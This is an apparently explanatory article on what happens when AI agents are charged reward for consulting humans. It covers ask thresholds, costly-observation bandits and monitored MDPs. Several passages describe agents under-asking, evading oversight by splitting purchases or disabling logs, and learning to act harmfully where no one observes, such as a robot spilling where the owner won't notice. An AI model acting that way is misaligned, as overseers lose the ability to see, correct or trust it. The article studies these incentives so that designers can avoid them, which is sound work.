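# Incentive effects when an AI agent bears the cost of asking for human oversight

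## What does it mean for an agent to pay for human oversight?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as editing code, booking travel or steering a robot, to achieve a goal. In reinforcement learning, designers express the goal as a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as it can over time. Such an agent consults a person when it expects more reward from consulting than from going ahead alone. Because people have limited attention, some designers subtract an amount from the reward each time the agent consults someone. The agent "pays" for oversight only through this deduction, and the person it consults receives nothing.

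An agent may pay for a reward label, an answer, permission or a correction. A reward label is a person's score for something the agent has just done. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that see their reward only if they pay to look. An answer supplies a fact or preference that the agent lacks, such as which time zone defines a business day in a sales report. Permission lets the agent go ahead with an action it has already chosen. A correction changes what the agent is doing or its goal. A request for any of these counts as a question, or query.

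Agents routinely ask people for answers and permission as they work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined half a million completed turns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and sorted them by why the agent had stopped. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague request, and in 11% to get approval before acting. People also step in without being asked, and 32% of their interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. In principle, a charge for questions does not apply to these interruptions.

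### The human's cost and the agent's charge

A question uses up someone's time whether or not the agent pays for it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled one person answering questions from several agents at once. They separated the interruption when a question arrives, the time spent answering it, and the delay to every unfinished task. If an agent finds the answer in old records and withdraws its question, the person has been interrupted but spends no time answering. Because the person takes one question at a time, a question that one agent could have settled by itself may also delay another agent's question that only the person can settle. For reward labels, the expense may be something other than a person's time. In a clinical trial, an example from Krueger's group, the label is a patient's outcome, and learning it takes an expensive medical test.

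All of this is the human's cost. The charge, *c*, is the amount the designer subtracts from the agent's reward for a question, and it may not match that cost. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained coding and research agents with simulated users. They subtracted 0.1 for each question that the user thought about and could not answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to read documentation or code. These figures rank questions by burden but don't measure anyone's time. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) did not base the charge on the helper's cost at all. Their agent could call on a stronger model or a search procedure, and they set the charge to keep its requests within a fixed budget. A tighter budget requires a higher charge, even though each request burdens the helper as much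 as before.

Designers penalize an agent for asking questions in the hope of getting the same work with less effort from the user. An agent trained on task success alone has no reason to save the user's time. Sun and his co-authors trained one version of their model that way and another with the penalties added. On a code-search task with vague instructions, the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user was about 42% in the first version and 87% in the second, while the task score barely changed (56.8 against 55.5). The result depends on simulated users and on the designers' own definition of effort, which also counted a wrong solution delivered without a question as a heavy burden.

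### When is an answer worth its price?

The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do with an answer than without it. The idea comes from 1960s decision theory, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to language model agents in *Value of Information*. The agent starts with beliefs about what the user wants and calculates the expected payoff of its best available action. For each possible reply to a question, it then revises those beliefs and calculates the expected payoff of the action that would now be best. It averages these payoffs, weighted by how likely each reply is. The value of the question is this average minus the expected payoff of acting now. The agent asks the question with the highest value net of *c*, and stops asking once no question has a positive net value.

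Suppose an agent is 60% sure that a traveller prefers the cheaper of two flights, and the right booking is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. Booking the cheap flight now is worth 6 points in expectation. A truthful reply would raise that to 10, so the question is worth 4. A question about the traveller's favourite seat is worth nothing if both flights offer the same seats, however uncertain the agent is about the reply. A question's value depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. In one of Dong's tests, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, so with equal uncertainty the agent could justify giving up ten times as many points for an answer about the diagnosis.

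The definition also explains what goes wrong when questions are free (*c* = 0). A reply that the agent can ignore never lowers its expected payoff, so the agent gains by asking whenever there is any chance that the reply will change its choice. The person answering, however, can be worse off. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) remark in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a test of whether coding agents ask about gaps in their instructions, that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

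For a single decision the comparison shrinks to one line. Let the agent's best guess be right with probability *p*. A wrong action costs it an error loss *L*, a right action costs nothing, and a question costs *c* and always brings the correct answer. Acting at once then costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while asking costs *c* for certain. So the agent asks when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

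If a wrong guess costs the agent *L* = 4 and asking costs it *c* = 1, the agent asks when its confidence is below 1 − 1/4, or 75%. When it is 60% sure, it expects to lose 1.6 by guessing, so it asks. When it is 90% sure, it expects to lose 0.4, so it guesses. If *c* rises to 3, the threshold drops to 25%, and the agent guesses even when it is 60% sure, because the expected loss of 1.6 is less than the cost of asking. It then never asks about a yes-or-no question, because it is always at least 50% sure of the likelier answer.

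Whether that is good depends on the human's cost, which may not have changed. Suppose a question really costs the person 1, an error costs 4, and the agent's confidence in a decision is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The average cost per decision, including the person's time and the errors, is then as follows.

| Charge *c* | Agent asks when *p* is below | Share of decisions with a question | Average real cost per decision |
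|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 0.875 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 1.375 |
| 4 or more | 0% | 0% | 2.000 |

The charge works best when it equals the human's cost. At a charge of 3, the agent asks a third as often as it does at 1, and people are worse off than if it had asked about everything.

Chow stated this rule in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it with a loss of 1 for an error and *c* for declining. The classifier should decline when its best guess has a probability below 1 − *c* of being right. It doesn't need to know that probability exactly. If *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so the classifier should keep its guess whether the guess is 88% or 96% likely to be right.

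*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for a language model that must either act on its own prediction or hand the case to a person, and proves that every other threshold has a higher expected cost. In its model, the person bears both costs. A reward-maximising agent calculates its threshold from the *c* and *L* in its own reward, so it reaches the person's preferred threshold only if the ratio between them matches the person's.

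Their proof also assumes that the agent is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 75% chance of rain, it rains about 75% of the time. An agent that always overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points stops asking once its true chance reaches 65%, where guessing costs 1.4 on average and asking costs 1. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction, and they found that language models differ widely in both their biases and the thresholds they act on. An agent can therefore ask at the wrong times even if the designer sets the charge perfectly.

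Whether an agent should ask depends on more than how unsure it is. The one-line rule assumes that the agent must stop and wait for an answer, but an agent with other work can ask early and carry on in the meantime. Wang et al. show that this can make an early question worthwhile. They also show that when several agents share one person, no method that scores each agent's question separately always picks the best one to answer first.

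### Asking less, under-asking and evading oversight

Suppose an agent asks its user forty questions a week, its designers start charging it for asking, and a month later it asks ten a week. That drop could mean very different things.

The agent may have less to ask about because it has learned the user's habits or now searches past records before asking. It might be 90% sure where it used to be 60% sure. With *L* = 4 and a human's cost of 1, it should then go ahead under the rule, and the person is better off not being asked.

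The agent may also have stopped asking even though it knows no more than before. This is under-asking: asking less often than would be best once error losses and the human's cost are both counted. In the example above, an agent facing a charge of 3 under-asks whenever its confidence is between 25% and 75%. Its reward favors this behavior, so the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standard. An observer can't distinguish under-asking from honest learning by counting questions alone, and also has to know what the agent didn't know. For this reason, Trinh's team planted gaps in each task and counted how many of them the agent's questions uncovered.

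An agent evades oversight when it acts so that humans cannot see, question or stop it, for example by splitting a purchase to stay under an approval limit or turning off the log that a reviewer would have read. This goes further than under-asking, which leaves the person free to look in and object. An agent might evade oversight even while asking plenty of harmless questions. The one-shot rule does not cover evasion, because under it the agent can only act or ask. To benefit from evasion, the agent needs some further action available and a reason to prefer it, such as a reward that falls whenever a person steps in.

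Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with interventions that its creators regard as corrective, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist them. Hudson (2025) applies the word to goals, and calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to that goal. On either account, evading oversight is incompatible with corrigibility, but under-asking is compatible with it, because an agent that rarely asks may still stop as soon as someone tells it to.

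### When errors cost the agent nothing

So far the agent's reward has included the full loss from its mistakes, but often it includes only part of that loss or none of it. If it includes none, *L* is zero in the rule and the condition for asking becomes 0 > *c*, which no positive charge satisfies. The agent then does best by never asking, even when it is certain that its guess is wrong, and a charge of a thousandth of a point has the same effect as a charge of a thousand points.

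This can happen even if the loss doesn't vanish. Suppose reviewers catch only one error in four, and uncaught errors don't affect the reward. An error that does 4 units of harm to people then reduces the agent's reward by 1 on average. If the charge is also 1, the threshold falls from 75% to zero, even though the charge exactly matches the burden on the human. Krueger et al. avoid this in their model by counting every reward toward the agent's objective, including rewards the agent never observes, but a training process that can score only what somebody noticed doesn't guarantee this.

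Ordinary benchmarks produce the same extreme case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines ten, nine of which give one point for a correct result and none for anything else. Admitting ignorance therefore loses as many points as a wrong answer. In the terms of the rule, *c* equals *L*, and declining to answer is never the best response. The paper proposes deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing improves the expected score only when confidence is above *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. A wrong answer then scores 4 points less than a right one and an abstention scores 1 point less, which matches the earlier example of *L* = 4 and *c* = 1.

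Trinh's group argues that current training rewards finished tasks and responses that people prefer, and that neither signal penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Their own training reward subtracted 0.1 for a useless question and added 0.3 for one that identified a real gap, with a further bonus at the end for the share of gaps found. An agent that never asked would receive nothing from any of these terms, so asking a well-aimed question scored higher than staying silent.

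Most designers who deduct reward each time an agent asks a question hope it will find out what it can by itself and ask a person when the answer matters. But if the reward also misses some of the agent's errors, the same deduction favours an agent that guesses instead of asking. The agent may therefore learn either to use human oversight sparingly or to avoid it.

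## How often does an agent look at its reward when each look costs something?

The one-line rule compares the charge with the error loss in a single decision, where the answer is used only once. A reward label can stay useful for much longer, because an agent that learns how well an action worked can use that knowledge each time it faces the same choice. The label's value therefore depends on how many more times the agent will face that choice.

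*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates the problem with a medical trial. Two treatments are cheap to give, but a doctor's evaluation of the outcome costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments have almost the same average results. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, even if nobody knows yet which treatment is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't find that point, because it assumes that seeing a reward costs nothing.

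### Paying to see the reward

In active reinforcement learning, as Krueger and colleagues define it, the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to see the reward for it. Each look subtracts *c* from the total reward that the agent tries to maximise, and unseen rewards still count towards that total. The person supplies only reward labels and gives no advice about what to do. In this model, labels arrive immediately, although Krueger and colleagues point out that keeping a person on call to provide them is expensive.

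The simplest version is a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The agent faces the same few actions, or arms, in every round. Each arm pays a random reward around a fixed average, and the agent doesn't know the averages. Over *n* rounds its regret is

Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − *R*ₜ + *cQ*ₜ) ],

where E stands for the expected value, the sum runs over all rounds, μ* is the average reward of the best arm, *R*ₜ is the reward in round *t*, and *Q*ₜ is 1 if the agent pays to look in that round and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one arm pays 0.7 on average and the other 0.5. In 100 rounds an agent picks the worse arm 10 times and looks 20 times, at a charge of 0.5 per look. Its expected regret is 10 × 0.2 for the bad picks plus 20 × 0.5 for the looks, or 12 in all. Looking was five times as expensive as choosing badly, but without any looks the agent might have picked the worse arm for all 100 rounds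 and lost 20.

If there is no penalty for looking at the reward, this is an ordinary bandit problem. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should never look and should pick the arm it believed was best at the start. For penalties in between, the agent has to decide how many times to look, and the usual reinforcement learning methods help little with that.

### Why the usual methods don't look

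Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, adding a bonus to the estimated reward of each uncertain action and then acting as if the raised estimates were true. This works well in an ordinary bandit because it leads the agent to try uncertain arms, and the agent sees the reward each time. It fails in the active version because an agent that treats its estimates as true expects to learn nothing from a look, so it never accepts the cost of looking. It may keep picking an uncertain arm forever without finding out its reward.

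Schulze and Evans describe the same failure in two other standard methods. Thompson sampling draws one possible world at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if that world were real, which again leaves nothing to learn. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience. An action with a look always earns *c* less than the same action without one, so a Q-learner learns not to look.

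Calculating the value of information can still mislead the agent if it values one look at a time. Suppose arm A has succeeded in 7 of the 10 rounds when the agent looked at it, and arm B in 4 of 10. One more success would raise B's record to 5 out of 11, or 45%, and one more failure would lower A's to 7 out of 11, or 64%. Neither result would change the agent's choice, so by this calculation the next look is worth nothing. But B may be the better arm, and with thousands of rounds to go, another thirty looks could easily gain more reward than they cost. As Krueger and colleagues note, an agent that considers only the next look will stop too early. It asks too little at any positive charge, even one that exactly matches the human's cost.

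An agent can solve this problem exactly by planning over every possible sequence of looks and results. For two arms with yes-or-no rewards, the number of belief states grows as the fourth power of the number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds there are about 10¹⁶ states, so practical agents need an approximation.

### The price of changing one's mind

Krueger and colleagues propose the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates *m*, the number of looks in a row that it would take for the second-best arm to draw level with the best. It also estimates how much reward it would lose, over all the remaining rounds, by committing to its current favourite now. It pays for a look only if

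*c* × *m* < α × (expected loss from committing now),

where α is a number that the designer sets to make the agent more or less eager to look. Otherwise it commits to its favourite and never looks again.

Suppose α = 1 and *c* = 2. If the agent needs about 10 looks to change its mind, the total cost would be 20. Early on, it may expect to lose 50 by committing, so it keeps looking. Later, with fewer rounds left to benefit from a better choice, the expected loss may have dropped to 15. This is less than the cost of 20, so the agent stops looking. The heuristic avoids the mistake of the one-look calculation because it compares the cost of a whole run of looks with the total gain that run might bring.

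Krueger's group tested the heuristic on bandits of 10,000 rounds, with charges of 2 and 50 per look. It never quite beat its best rival, but it coped better with different charges. Two rivals sometimes did badly because they ignored the charge when deciding whether to look. In a six-armed bandit with a charge of 2, where the best arm had an average reward of 0.7 and the next best 0.5, the heuristic slightly outperformed a policy that stopped looking at a time fixed in advance. It was also much less sensitive to its setting, which matters because a designer usually can't find the ideal stopping time by trial and error on the real task.

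### Some rewards are never worth seeing

In most tasks an action also changes the agent's situation, or state, and so affects which rewards it can reach next. In an example that Krueger and colleagues call the long-Y, the agent follows a ten-step path along a corridor that splits in two at the far end. It passes through every corridor state whatever it decides, so learning the rewards there cannot improve its decisions, and only the two states beyond the split are worth looking at. Similarly, a chess player gains nothing by learning how good the starting position is, because every game starts from it.

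One of their algorithms estimates how much better the agent would do per episode (one run through the task) if it knew a particular reward. It multiplies that by the number of episodes left, divides by *c*, and looks at the reward roughly that many times. If knowing a reward would add 0.02 per episode and 1,000 episodes remain, the agent looks 20 times when *c* is 1 and twice when *c* is 10. It never looks in the corridor of the long-Y, however small *c* is, because knowing the rewards there adds nothing.

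Over 4,096 episodes with charges of 1 and 10 per look, the algorithms that valued each reward separately did best in the long-Y, as expected. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, they earned more reward but spent too much on looks. An approach that simulated the whole run in advance for several numbers of looks, then picked the number that worked best, did better there. At the higher charge, an agent that never looked did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger's group attributes this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic starting beliefs, and cautions that these tests were not rigorous.

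An agent that skips most of its rewards in the long-Y is therefore behaving perfectly, and it under-asks only if it neglects the fork.

### Planning ahead by simulation

Schulze and Evans tried to get closer to the exact solution with tree search, the method behind game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. Before each action, their agent samples possible worlds from its beliefs and simulates what would happen if it did or didn't look at its reward. They started from the existing algorithm BAMCP, which finds the best policy if it can run unlimited simulations.

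BAMCP played 30 rounds of a two-armed bandit in which the arms paid off 20% and 80% of the time and each look at the reward subtracted 0.5 from its total. The ideal agent certainly looks in the first few rounds. Even with 200,000 simulations, BAMCP almost never looked, and its rewards were closer to those of an agent choosing at random than to the best possible.

Schulze and Evans attribute the failure to circular reasoning in the agent's planning. The agent looks at its reward only if looking raises its total reward in simulation, which requires the simulated agent to use what it saw. But BAMCP simulated the later rounds with a simple policy that learned only from real looks. Because the agent had never looked, that policy had learned nothing, and the simulations showed no benefit from looking.

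Their improved version, BAMCP++, lets the policy learn from simulated rewards as well, and averages several simulations before comparing looking with not looking. On bandits of more than about 15 rounds, it came close to the score of an agent that is charged for three looks and then always picks the better arm. At 12 rounds, it still skipped looks that the ideal agent would have taken. At 15 rounds, even after 100,000 simulations, it wrongly rated not looking as the better first move. Rough planning tends to undervalue looks because the charge is certain and immediate, while the benefit comes later and only if the agent then plays well.

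The results on larger tasks were mixed. Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with a version of the mind-changing heuristic and with a simple rule that looks at each action's reward the first *N* times the agent takes that action and then stops. The agent's only choice comes at the end in "late fork" tasks, as in the long-Y, and at the start in "early fork" tasks, where every later reward is relevant to that choice and so is worth seeing.

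| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First *N* looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks (average) | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

The fork tasks shown here take five steps per episode, and the highest possible score equals the number of episodes. BAMCP++ fell behind when it had to plan over 250 steps with the same number of simulations. On the random tasks, the heuristic made the agent look at its reward far too often unless Schulze and Evans tuned it. Their version replaced the estimate of *m* with a fixed number, which may explain why it did worse than in the bandit tests. In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material* (2023), Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues found that the original heuristic outperformed BAMCP++ on the small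 two-armed bandit and needed far less computation.

### How much does a charge slow learning?

These experiments leave open how well any agent could do. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, answered that for bandits. One of their examples is the moderation of short-lived messages, where software has to decide at once and a human judgment of whether it decided correctly costs extra. They proved that over *T* rounds, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

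*c*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3).

The corresponding order for ordinary bandits is *T*^(1/2), where "order" means the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors. Over 10,000 rounds, *T*^(1/2) is 100 and *T*^(2/3) is about 464. Over a million rounds, they are 1,000 and 10,000. Multiplying the charge for each look by eight doubles the *T*^(2/3) bound.

A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. Suppose two arms differ by Δ in average reward. Because rewards vary randomly, the agent needs to see about 1/Δ² of them to tell which arm is better. If each look costs *c*, finding the better arm costs about *c*/Δ². Settling for the wrong arm loses up to *T*Δ in reward over the whole run. The agent is worst off when these two amounts are equal, which happens at Δ = (*c*/*T*)^(1/3), where each is *c*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3).

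In an ordinary bandit, learning loses reward only when the agent tries the worse arm, and each try loses Δ. Finding the better arm takes about 1/Δ² tries, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. Setting this equal to *T*Δ, the loss from always playing the worse arm, gives Δ = *T*^(−1/2) and a regret of *T*^(1/2). When each look at the reward has a cost, that cost stays the same even if the arms are nearly equal and trying the worse one loses almost no reward.

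So the agent should leave some differences unresolved. At *c* = 1 and *T* = 10,000, the critical difference is about 0.046, and at *c* = 8 it is about 0.093. Tucker and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that stops looking once it can tell the arms apart or any remaining difference is too small to be worth more looks. Giving up on close calls saves many looks. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) studied agents whose looks are limited but not charged against their reward. If a single arm is best, the number of looks such an agent needs grows only with the logarithm of *T*. If several arms tie for best, the number typically grows faster, because the agent cannot confirm a tie.

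### How many labels should the agent buy?

Tucker and colleagues also describe a simpler method that fixes the number of reward labels in advance. The agent runs an ordinary bandit algorithm and requests a label in each of the first *n* rounds. After that, it keeps using what it has learned but requests no more labels.

A good bandit algorithm loses at most *K*√*n* in its first *n* rounds, where *K* is a constant that depends on the algorithm and the number of arms. That is *K*/√*n* per round. The method assumes that the agent does no worse per round after it stops looking than it did on average before. Over all *T* rounds it then loses at most *TK*/√*n* through its choice of arms, and it pays *cn* for labels. The total is at most

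*cn* + *TK*/√*n*.

The first term rises with every label and the second falls. To find the lowest point, take the derivative with respect to *n* and set it to zero:

*c* − *TK*/(2*n*^(3/2)) = 0,

so *n*^(3/2) = *TK*/(2*c*), and therefore

*n* = (*TK*/2*c*)^(2/3).

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. Substituting *n* into the total gives regret that grows as *c*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3). This matches the lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case.

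With *T* = 10,000 and *K* = 1, a charge of 1 per look gives *n* = 5,000^(2/3), or about 292 looks. A charge of 8 gives 625^(2/3), or about 73, so multiplying the charge by eight cuts the number of looks to a quarter.

The formula assumes that *c* is the true cost of a label. If the designer's charge differs from the human's cost, the agent requests the wrong number of labels. The next table keeps the human's cost at 1 per label and varies only the charge.

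| Charge *c* | Labels bought | Human's cost of the labels | Most it can lose by wrong choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1,170 | 1,170 | 292 | 1,462 |
| 1 | 292 | 292 | 585 | 877 |
| 8 | 73 | 73 | 1,170 | 1,243 |

As with a single decision, the total is lowest when the charge equals the human's cost. But here, charging eight times that cost raises the total less than charging one eighth of it, because the agent learns most of what it needs from the first few dozen labels and less from each later one.

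Setting *K* = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but gives small numbers. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the constant that Tucker and colleagues used in their experiments is about 37, which gives roughly 3,200 labels at a charge of 1. Raising the charge to 8 still cuts the number to a quarter. For any *K*, the share of rounds in which the agent looks shrinks as the run gets longer. With *K* = 1 and *c* = 1, the agent looks in 2.9% of rounds in a run of 10,000 and 0.3% in a run of ten million.

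Requesting a fixed number of labels is wasteful when the problem is easy. In tests with two arms, the fixed method lost about the same amount whether the arms were far apart or close together. Methods that adapted to the observed rewards did better on some problems, but none was best on every problem. The mind-changing heuristic stopped requesting labels earlier than the adaptive methods of Tucker and colleagues and was much more likely to settle on the worse arm. This did little harm when the arms were close or the run was short, but more when settling on the wrong arm meant a large loss of reward. The heuristic did better than the fixed method at high charges, but worse at charges of 1 or less.

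The charge for a look may also vary between actions, since a person can check a short factual answer quickly but an expert may need hours to check a long proof or legal argument. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) models these varying charges and assumes that similar actions have similar rewards. Its algorithm, C3-GP, looks at an action with a low charge when that reveals enough about one with a high charge. In a test where the high-charge actions had similar low-charge ones, its regret barely changed as the highest charge rose, while the regret of the earlier methods increased. This approach depends on the rewards actually being similar. If a model's short answers are a poor guide to its long ones, an agent that learns mostly from labels on short answers may be confidently wrong about the work that people find hardest to check.

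### Once it stops, it never looks again

In all these bandit methods, the agent looks at its reward for a while and then stops for good. Tucker and colleagues explain that this happens when the agent decides whether to look by applying a fixed rule to what it has observed so far. Once it skips a look, it has no new observations, so the rule gives the same result in every later round.

A rule that also depended on the time could in principle make the agent start looking again after it had stopped. Krueger and colleagues argue that this would be a mistake. An agent that skips a look has the same information in the next round but one round fewer in which to use a label, so a label that wasn't worth the charge before is worth even less now.

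Schur and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. For any policy, including one that looks at random or resumes looking after long breaks, some two-phase policy does at least as well on average, whatever rewards the arms give. This two-phase policy looks in every round of the first phase, then picks a single arm and never looks again.

The proof shows that the agent loses nothing by exploring first and then committing, because the original policy can be rearranged that way. Suppose that policy looks in rounds 1 to 50 and again in rounds 5,001 to 5,050. The agent learns nothing in the rounds between, so it can work out what it would have done in them without playing them. It therefore takes all 100 looks at the start, in the same order. Then it picks at random one of the choices the original policy would have made without looking, and repeats it for the rest of the run. The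 rearranged policy uses the same number of labels and has the same expected reward.

The argument depends on the arms' average rewards staying fixed. A label from round 30 is as informative about an arm as a label from round 5,030 only if those averages don't change.

An agent can start looking again if each round brings new information for free. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some features of the case before it acts, such as who is reading a news page and which articles are available. It may skip a hundred familiar cases and then pay to see the reward in an unfamiliar one. Tucker and colleagues' method keeps an upper limit on the agent's possible loss per round. It estimates how much seeing one reward would lower that limit, multiplies by the rounds remaining, and pays to look if the product exceeds the charge, *c*. If a look would lower the limit by 0.001, it is worth 5 with 5,000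 rounds left and 0.5 with 500 left. If *c* is 1, the agent looks only in the first case.

Even with label costs deducted, this method did as well on records from Yahoo's front page as a model trained on all the data without those costs. It suits human oversight better than a fixed number of looks because the agent asks about the cases it understands least. But it still assumes that the same case always deserves the same response.

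### What if people change their minds?

The models assume a fixed world, so these results don't directly show what happens to oversight when circumstances change. What follows is an inference from them.

Suppose the agent above requests its 292 labels, settles on an arm and stops looking. At round 5,000 the person's wishes change, and another arm is now better by 0.2 per round. Over the remaining 5,000 rounds the agent loses 1,000, which is more than the 877 that was supposed to cover the whole run, labels included. Its observations are the same whether or not the person is satisfied, so it has no reason to request another label.

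The agent hasn't evaded oversight, and by its own assumptions it has asked often enough. In these models, a person's judgment reaches the agent only when the agent chooses to look, whereas a real person could notice the problem and step in. A designer who relied only on the agent's looks couldn't tell from its silence whether people were still satisfied. Features of the case help only if they reflect the change. An agent that sees a new kind of request may start asking again, but it won't if the requests look the same and people now want something different.

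Research on bandits with changing rewards supports the inference. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, notes that a neglected arm can become the best one without any change in the reward of the arm the agent is using. The agent must therefore keep checking the other arms, even though it sees its chosen arm's reward for free in Zhang's model. If rewards have no random variation and never change, trying each arm once is enough. If the averages may drift by a total of 1 over the run, the unavoidable regret with two arms and 10,000 rounds rises from the order of 2 to the order of 140. An agent that has stopped looking at its rewards is worse off, because it cannot see its chosen arm's reward either.

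*Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) studies an agent whose rewards change over time and who has a fixed budget of looks instead of a charge for each one. To halve its worst-case regret, this agent needs about eight times as many looks, because its old observations go out of date. It would need only about four times as many if the rewards didn't change.

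Their algorithm spreads its looks over the whole run, adds more when it falls behind an even pace, and starts learning afresh when the rewards it sees no longer match its estimates. With a budget of *B* looks over *T* rounds, it is designed to make gaps of more than *T*/√*B* rounds between looks unlikely. For 2,500 looks in 10,000 rounds, that is 200 rounds. Many of those looks will only confirm what the agent already believed, which would make them unnecessary if people's wishes were fixed, but the agent needs them to detect changes when those wishes may change.

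## Can an agent gain by leaving its reward unseen?

In active reinforcement learning, an agent that chooses not to observe its reward avoids the charge for observing it but still bears the loss from a harmful action. This holds only if unobserved rewards count towards the agent's objective and asking does not change the goal that the reward measures. If either condition fails, the agent may do better by leaving its reward unobserved, sometimes even when asking is free.

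### If nobody saw it, does it count?

Suppose an agent has 100 rounds and two actions. The harmful action is worth −2 each time and the good action +1, but the agent doesn't know this at the start. Seeing a reward costs *c* = 1.5.

If unseen rewards count toward the agent's total, it can try each action once and look at the reward both times. The two rewards are −2 and 1, and looking deducts 3 in total, so the agent has −4 after two rounds. It then repeats the good action for the other 98 rounds without looking, gains 1 each time, and finishes with 94.

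Suppose the agent's score includes a reward only when somebody observes that reward, so an unobserved round adds zero. An observed round adds 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 with the good action and −3.5 with the harmful one. Both are below zero, so the agent does best by leaving every round unobserved. Its score is then 0 whichever action it takes, so it has no reason to prefer the good one, even though taking the harmful action 100 times would do 200 units of harm.

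A lower charge produces the opposite mistake. At *c* = 0.2, an observed round with the good action adds 0.8, more than any unobserved round can add. The agent therefore observes its reward in every round, even long after it has learned which action is good.

| Unseen rewards count | Charge *c* | Looks in 100 rounds | Real total after charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 1.5 | 2 | 94 |
| In full | 0.2 | 2 | 96.6 |
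| As zero | 1.5 | 0 | between −200 and 100 |
| As zero | 0.2 | 100 | 77 |

A training program makes this mistake by default if it adds up the scores that reviewers enter and treats a missing score as zero.

### Separating the task from the monitor

In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) proposed a model that distinguishes a missing reward from a reward of zero. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The monitored version has two such processes: the environment, which is the task itself, and the monitor, which reveals the task's rewards and can be, for example, a person or a sensor.

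At each step the agent takes an action in both, for instance wiping a table and calling the owner over to look. The environment produces a reward *r*ᵉ. The monitor produces its own reward *r*ᵐ, which is −*c* if the agent pays for a look. The agent always sees *r*ᵐ, but in place of *r*ᵉ it may see only the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved". Its objective is still the sum of both rewards,

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (*r*ᵉₜ + *r*ᵐₜ),

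where γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards slightly less weight. The monitor controls what the agent sees of *r*ᵉ and has no effect on *r*ᵉ itself.

One example is a household robot that spills water while the owner is out. In the monitored model, the spill lowers the robot's total reward at once, and ⊥ means only that nobody told the robot. A simpler model could instead penalise the robot when the owner comes home and finds a wet floor, but the water may dry first, or the robot may learn to spill only where the owner won't notice. The monitored model also covers cases that active reinforcement learning leaves out. A request for someone to check may fail because nobody is there, or the robot may have to walk to a room with a sensor.

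The learning method matters as well as the objective, because it has to handle ⊥. In another of the paper's examples, a poor way of handling it can mislead the agent even when looking is free. The agent moves between three places, A, B and C. Going from B to A loses 10 and coming back gains 2. The trip from B to C and back loses 1 and gains 1, so the agent does best by going back and forth between B and C, which breaks even. If its learning method replaces ⊥ with zero, the agent goes to A without looking and looks only on the way back, so each round trip seems to gain 2 when it actually loses 8.

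Parisi and his co-authors compared several versions of Q-learning on a grid of nine squares, where reaching a goal earned a reward of 1 and each step of monitoring gave a reward of −0.2. Two of the three versions of the grid also had penalty squares with a reward of −10. In the third version, the agent had to press a button to switch monitoring on or off instead of asking for it directly. The next table shows the behaviour three of the methods settled on.

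| What the method does with ⊥ | No penalty squares | Penalty squares | Penalty squares and a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as zero | Asks on reaching the goal | Crosses penalty squares unobserved, asks at the goal | Crosses penalty squares, switches monitoring on, goes to the goal |
| Skips that step when learning | Asks at every step | Asks at every step | Moves at random while monitoring is off |
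| Fills in an estimate | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

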